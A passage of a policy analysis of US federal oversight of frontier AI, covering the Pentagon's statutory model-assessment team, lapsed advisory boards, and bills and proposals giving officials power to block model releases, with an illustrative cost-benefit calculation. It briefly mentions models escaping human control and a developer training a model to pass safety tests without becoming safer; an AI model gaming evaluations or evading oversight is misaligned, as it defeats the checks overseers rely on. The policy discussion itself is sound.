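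The board did not survive, even though its members included some of the most powerful executives in the industry. The executives may not have tried very hard to keep it, since they had other ways to reach the new administration. In September 2026, executives from several of the same companies signed the White House accord, which also had no statute behind it.

### The Pentagon's cross-functional team

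Congress required the Pentagon by statute to organize its own assessments of AI. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the defense secretary to create a "cross-functional team" drawn from different parts of the department. AGORA reproduces the section in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

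The department's chief digital and AI officer leads the team. The other members represent the information and AI chiefs of the military departments, the combatant commands (which direct military operations) and the Joint Staff, along with senior officials for research and purchasing. The law gives no seats to companies or outside experts, so FACA would not apply.

The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation rules. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon is considering. The framework must include a procedure for using other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could use a CAISI evaluation instead of repeating the same tests.

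The team reviews models for the Pentagon as a customer. It has no role in deciding whether a developer may release a model to the public, though a company that wants a large military contract might change a model to meet the framework. The team's authority inside the Pentagon is also unclear, because the law requires the team to develop a process for approving particular uses of AI but does not say who will give the approval. The Pentagon had a similar problem in 2022, when Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, asked which issues a new AI council would decide and which it would only advise on, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*.

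The law sets these deadlines:

| Date | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| June 1, 2026 | Create the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in particular areas of the department's work |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| June 30, 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team |

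To count as "major," an AI system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support either military activities or the department's other work, and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial frontier models, far exceeds the user minimum. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

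The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A hacking tool used by 50 specialists could do more damage than a chatbot that helps thousands of people write memos, but the law would not require the Pentagon to assess the hacking tool. The law also excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA* that these exclusions may leave out the most powerful systems and those hardest to monitor.

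They also think the schedule may be too slow to keep up with new frontier models. Trump's national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the team's framework is due, so the Pentagon could settle how it buys frontier models before it decides how to assess them.

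### What the Pentagon has done so far

Public records do not clearly show whether the Pentagon created the team by June 1. The law requires the defense secretary to brief Congress within 30 days of creating the team but does not require a public announcement, so it may exist without outsiders knowing.

Section 1535 of the same act also required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on how the military should prepare for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed, and they note that the law gives it no dedicated staff or budget. Senator Jim Banks had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the plans. Even one senator's attention may help, because the Pentagon is less likely to neglect a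 committee that a member of Congress keeps asking about.

The office of the chief digital and AI officer must lead the cross-functional team. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the officer down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that some analysts saw this as a possible sign that the department was giving AI less attention.

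The office has also been short of staff for this work. As of February 2026, it had filled three of the ten positions in its Responsible AI Division, which helps the department use AI safely and lawfully. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. By April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

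The division also ran a working council on responsible AI, which stopped meeting in late 2024 because officials had other priorities. It resumed in August 2025 but still had no charter defining its members' duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department said that while the council wasn't meeting, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

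A council without a charter can lapse because nobody has a duty to call a meeting. Section 1533 makes the cross-functional team less likely to lapse by giving it named members, deadlines and a secretary who has to answer to Congress.

The statute also offers some protection from Hegseth's push for speed. In January 2026 he announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" that, according to the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), can waive "nonstatutory requirements" that slow AI adoption. The team cannot waive the duty to assess major AI systems, because Congress imposed it. But Congress left the tests and pass marks to the department, so officials could comply with a framework that demands very little. Hegseth's AI strategy gives them some encouragement to do so, because it directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks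 of imperfect alignment".

In October 2026, Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million to report problems directly to the Pentagon. A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports would help the cross-functional team because a model can pass an assessment and develop a problem later.

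### What a statute does not protect

A board created by statute can remain in existence but be unable to act. Congress also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether the government's counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. In early 2025 Trump fired its Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. According to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*, the staff or the one remaining member could still publish a report on a surveillance project already under way, but the board itself could not.

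A statute might not have saved the cyber board's investigation either. Huffman's memo covered all of the department's advisory committees, however they were created. If Congress had created the cyber board, the department would probably have had to appoint new members eventually, but those members would still have had to restart the work on Salt Typhoon.

Budgets and staff are also vulnerable. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that many of those who left were senior experts. The White House proposed cutting the agency's funding by a further 8.1% in fiscal year 2027 (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The reactor committee is independent of the staff, but it will have less information if fewer experienced engineers are available to analyze applications and answer the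 committee's questions.

Comparing the reactor committee with the two homeland security boards also exaggerates how much it matters whether a board was created by statute or by order. The reactor committee was almost 68 years old when Trump ordered the cuts, and its reviews were an established part of licensing. The cyber board had existed for less than three years and the AI board for less than one. Trump also had a political reason to end the AI board, because it came from Biden's AI order, which he had promised to revoke.

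A body created without a statute can also last. CAISI outlived the order that led to its creation, and AI companies lobbied to preserve its role. A board can apparently gain some protection by doing work that the companies it reviews want done, but it could then lose their support if it issues a harsh finding.

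## Proposals for a body that could block a release

No US federal statute gives an agency general power to review frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an office to do this, but AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. The main proposals since then are a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two House texts by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it), and an outline by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

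| Proposal | Who reviews | Trigger | Power | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal license; the commerce secretary decides | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Temporary order against training, release or internal use | Hearing, then federal court |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | Voluntary evaluation | None over releases | No decision to appeal |
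| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Training with more than 10^26 operations | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | No special procedure |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed testers | "Unacceptable" risk from a frontier model | Block on training, release or internal use | A defined procedure, with details left open |

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer decide when to release a model, but the commerce secretary could overrule the developer in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Every developer above that threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's uses and risks by the day of release. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at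 least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

Those companies would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping human control.

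The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, or do so without a referral. A developer could ask for a hearing, where the department would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a law would make it harder to repeat the June letter against Anthropic. But officials could still cite another reason, such as export control, and a court would have to decide what their real grounds were.

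Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the power to halt a deployment, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would still make the first decision. It also pointed out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the point about timing, since the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have at least a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier.

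The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026, and was also referred to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill had not had a hearing by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

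### The Great American AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, ten times its current allocation. CAISI would evaluate models and develop voluntary standards, and large developers would have to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would protect CAISI from an administration that wanted to close it, but would not give it the authority to block a release.

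The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The provision that drew the most opposition would have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills, with the rules on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act. Eleven of the bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena reported.

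Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department run classified tests for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

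The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated with the testing could release a model the day after it failed every test. But the bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so the department might be able to delay a release by asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. The bill encourages this by requiring the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The Senate Commerce Committee received the bill the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since.

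### Amodei's outline and mandatory audits

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) went further than any of these bills. It proposes that agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models for loss of control and for biological, cyber and other national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds, which a qualified agency such as CAISSI would set. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that regulators would have to follow a clear procedure to block a model.

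Critics doubt that Anthropic will support a bill that matches the outline. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay. But he said the only federal bill the company had promoted, an October draft, would have let the government block models only if catastrophic harm was imminent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The company's position on an actual bill that gives the government broader power would be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

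Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House, proposed a milder measure in a New York Times op-ed in early May. They asked Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), which notes that Buchanan is also an outside adviser to Anthropic. An audit could expose a company that falsely claimed to test its models for biological risks, but it would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model it honestly reported was dangerous. Six companies have since voluntarily promised to use outside auditors under the White House accord, and the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of every large developer.

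Other lawmakers want a stronger government role. Representative Josh Gottheimer favors mandatory agency review and thinks private audits are not enough, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026). Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Trahan plans to push for independent experts to test leading models. The president could still veto a bill. In March his administration opposed creating a new federal body to write broad AI rules, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

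### Why advice may not be enough

Developers can ignore advice, and are most tempted to when following it would be expensive. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In his November essay he argued that if a single company backed away from voluntary commitments, that alone would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Blumenthal made a similar case for his bill, saying AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products.

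Trahan argues for civilian oversight on grounds of accountability as well as safety. Nolan quotes her as wanting it where it "can be seen and questioned". Officials already influence releases through private requests, and a statute could make them give their reasons and defend them in court.

Developers sometimes follow advice. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. A developer that rejects advice may be right, as Anthropic may have been when it refused to withdraw Fable 5. The power to block a release is most useful when developers reject good warnings, but it does the most damage if the body's warnings are wrong.

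### Objections to a power to block

David Sacks calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. In August he predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead, and said that the FAA and FDA take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Most of the years spent on a new drug go into research and trials, but the FDA's review alone would take far too long for an AI model. His objection is strong against a system in which every model needs permission, but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would allow a model's release unless the secretary intervened.

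Trump has also argued that competition with China calls for lighter rules. In response, Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips and cutting off China's remote access to data centers, which he thinks would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. If these measures fail, a delay in the United States could help Chinese developers catch up without making their models any safer.

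A second worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator or uses the rules to keep out competitors. Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking this. Small developers fear something similar from the August framework. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the opinion site Hot Air, argues that outside evaluators would come from a network of organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

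Limiting the rules to the largest companies would protect startups. In October, Sacks said some ideas in a draft written by Anthropic could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. But he thought its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually catch much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act's threshold starts ten times higher, and the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. A small model with dangerous abilities would therefore remain outside the law.

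The Act would also require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and a licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework handles the choice of verifiers better. It would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

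Sacks also expects political misuse. On a podcast released after the November elections, he predicted that regulators would refuse to approve a model until its developer dealt with their concerns about misinformation, leading to "a surveillance and censorship state". The FRONTIER Act would make this difficult, because misinformation alone would not meet its definition of catastrophic risk. The act would also require the secretary to publish final orders and send every order to Congress.

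These safeguards have gaps. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would choose the under secretary and could overrule them. A first, provisional order would not need a technical assessment, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order followed. A hostile secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for weeks on little evidence. But the Commerce Department did much the same in June without any of these limits, and Sacks defended its action.

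Adam Thierer, who favors lighter rules, objected to the August framework as a "de facto licensing regime". He also criticized its secrecy, which is an argument for publishing the rules but not for passing a licensing statute.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that the tests are good enough. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case review could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they continued dangerous work. Westover and Sheffield want to halt dangerous development instead. Someone who shares their doubts about the tests but thinks most models are safe could conclude the opposite, that officials should have no power to block releases on such weak evidence.

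### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a binding block does better than advice. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and 5% of them, or one, is dangerous. Tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average they flag 0.8 dangerous models and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 safe ones each year, so about 70% of the flagged models are safe. A binding block stops all of them. If the tests produce only advice, the result depends on who receives it:

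| Rule | Dangerous models stopped per year | Safe models stopped per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding block | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Advice heeded two times in three, regardless of merit | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| Advice to someone who heeds 90% of correct warnings and 40% of false ones | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Advice to someone who heeds 50% of correct warnings and 70% of false ones | 0.40 | 1.33 |

Let D be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model and S the loss from stopping a safe one. The binding block has a net benefit of 0.8D − 1.9S a year, which is positive if D is more than about 2.4 times S. Advice followed at random produces exactly two-thirds of the block's net benefit or harm. If the block does more harm than good, ignoring the tests altogether would be better than either.

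If every dangerous release caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the block would be worthwhile as long as stopping a safe model cost less than about $420 million. If only one dangerous release in ten caused that much, the limit would be $42 million. People who expect a model to cause a pandemic would use a far larger figure for the harm (D) and accept many more false alarms.

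Better tests also strengthen the case for a block. If tests catch 95% of dangerous models and flag 2% of safe ones, D needs to be 0.4 times S to justify a block, compared with 7.6 times S if they catch half of dangerous models and flag 20% of safe ones.

The comparison changes when the developer knows something the testers do not, such as that the public version will lack the tool that made a test result alarming. In the table's third row, replacing advice with a block stops 0.08 more dangerous models a year and 1.14 more safe ones, so a block is better only if D is over 14 times S. But a developer may also dismiss a correct warning because the model is its most capable and valuable product. In the fourth row, a block stops 0.4 more dangerous models and 0.57 more safe ones, so it is better than advice if D is more than about 1.4 times S.

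The example leaves out how developers would adapt. A company that expected a block might fix its model before the tests, which would make the power to block releases more useful than it appears from the figures. It might also train the model to pass the tests without making it safer.

### Holds, deadlines and blocks that lapse

Congress could also choose an intermediate design, such as the duty to respond in the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have 14 days after a verifier's report to describe in writing how they were carrying out its recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether those steps were adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that ignored the duty could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require the developer to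 satisfy the verifier. The exchange would still help officials distinguish a developer with a good reason to reject a warning from one that just wanted to launch.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a temporary hold. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the hold's effectiveness depends on CAISI's capacity. An understaffed center would miss deadlines, and developers would release models untested. The deadline would, however, protect developers from the endless queue that Sacks fears.

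Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it internally to improve their next frontier models. Safety work could continue during that time, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let development go too fast.

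A hold is most useful if reviewers use the time to examine the model further. Suppose, in the worked example, that a second test confirms 90% of the correct warnings and clears three-quarters of the false ones. The final block would then stop 0.72 dangerous models and about 0.48 safe ones a year. Another 1.4 safe models a year would be released late, which does much less harm than never releasing them.

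Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A developer that asked on the first day would have a decision by day 31, and the restriction would end by day 38 if there were no final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. To extend the block, the secretary would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

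The order lapses after 90 days unless officials justify renewing it, which protects a developer from a department that loses interest or never had much evidence. But the model may still be dangerous when the order lapses, and an overworked department could let the order expire by mistake. The bill also sets no limit on renewals, so a secretary could keep a temporary block in place indefinitely if the courts accepted each new finding.
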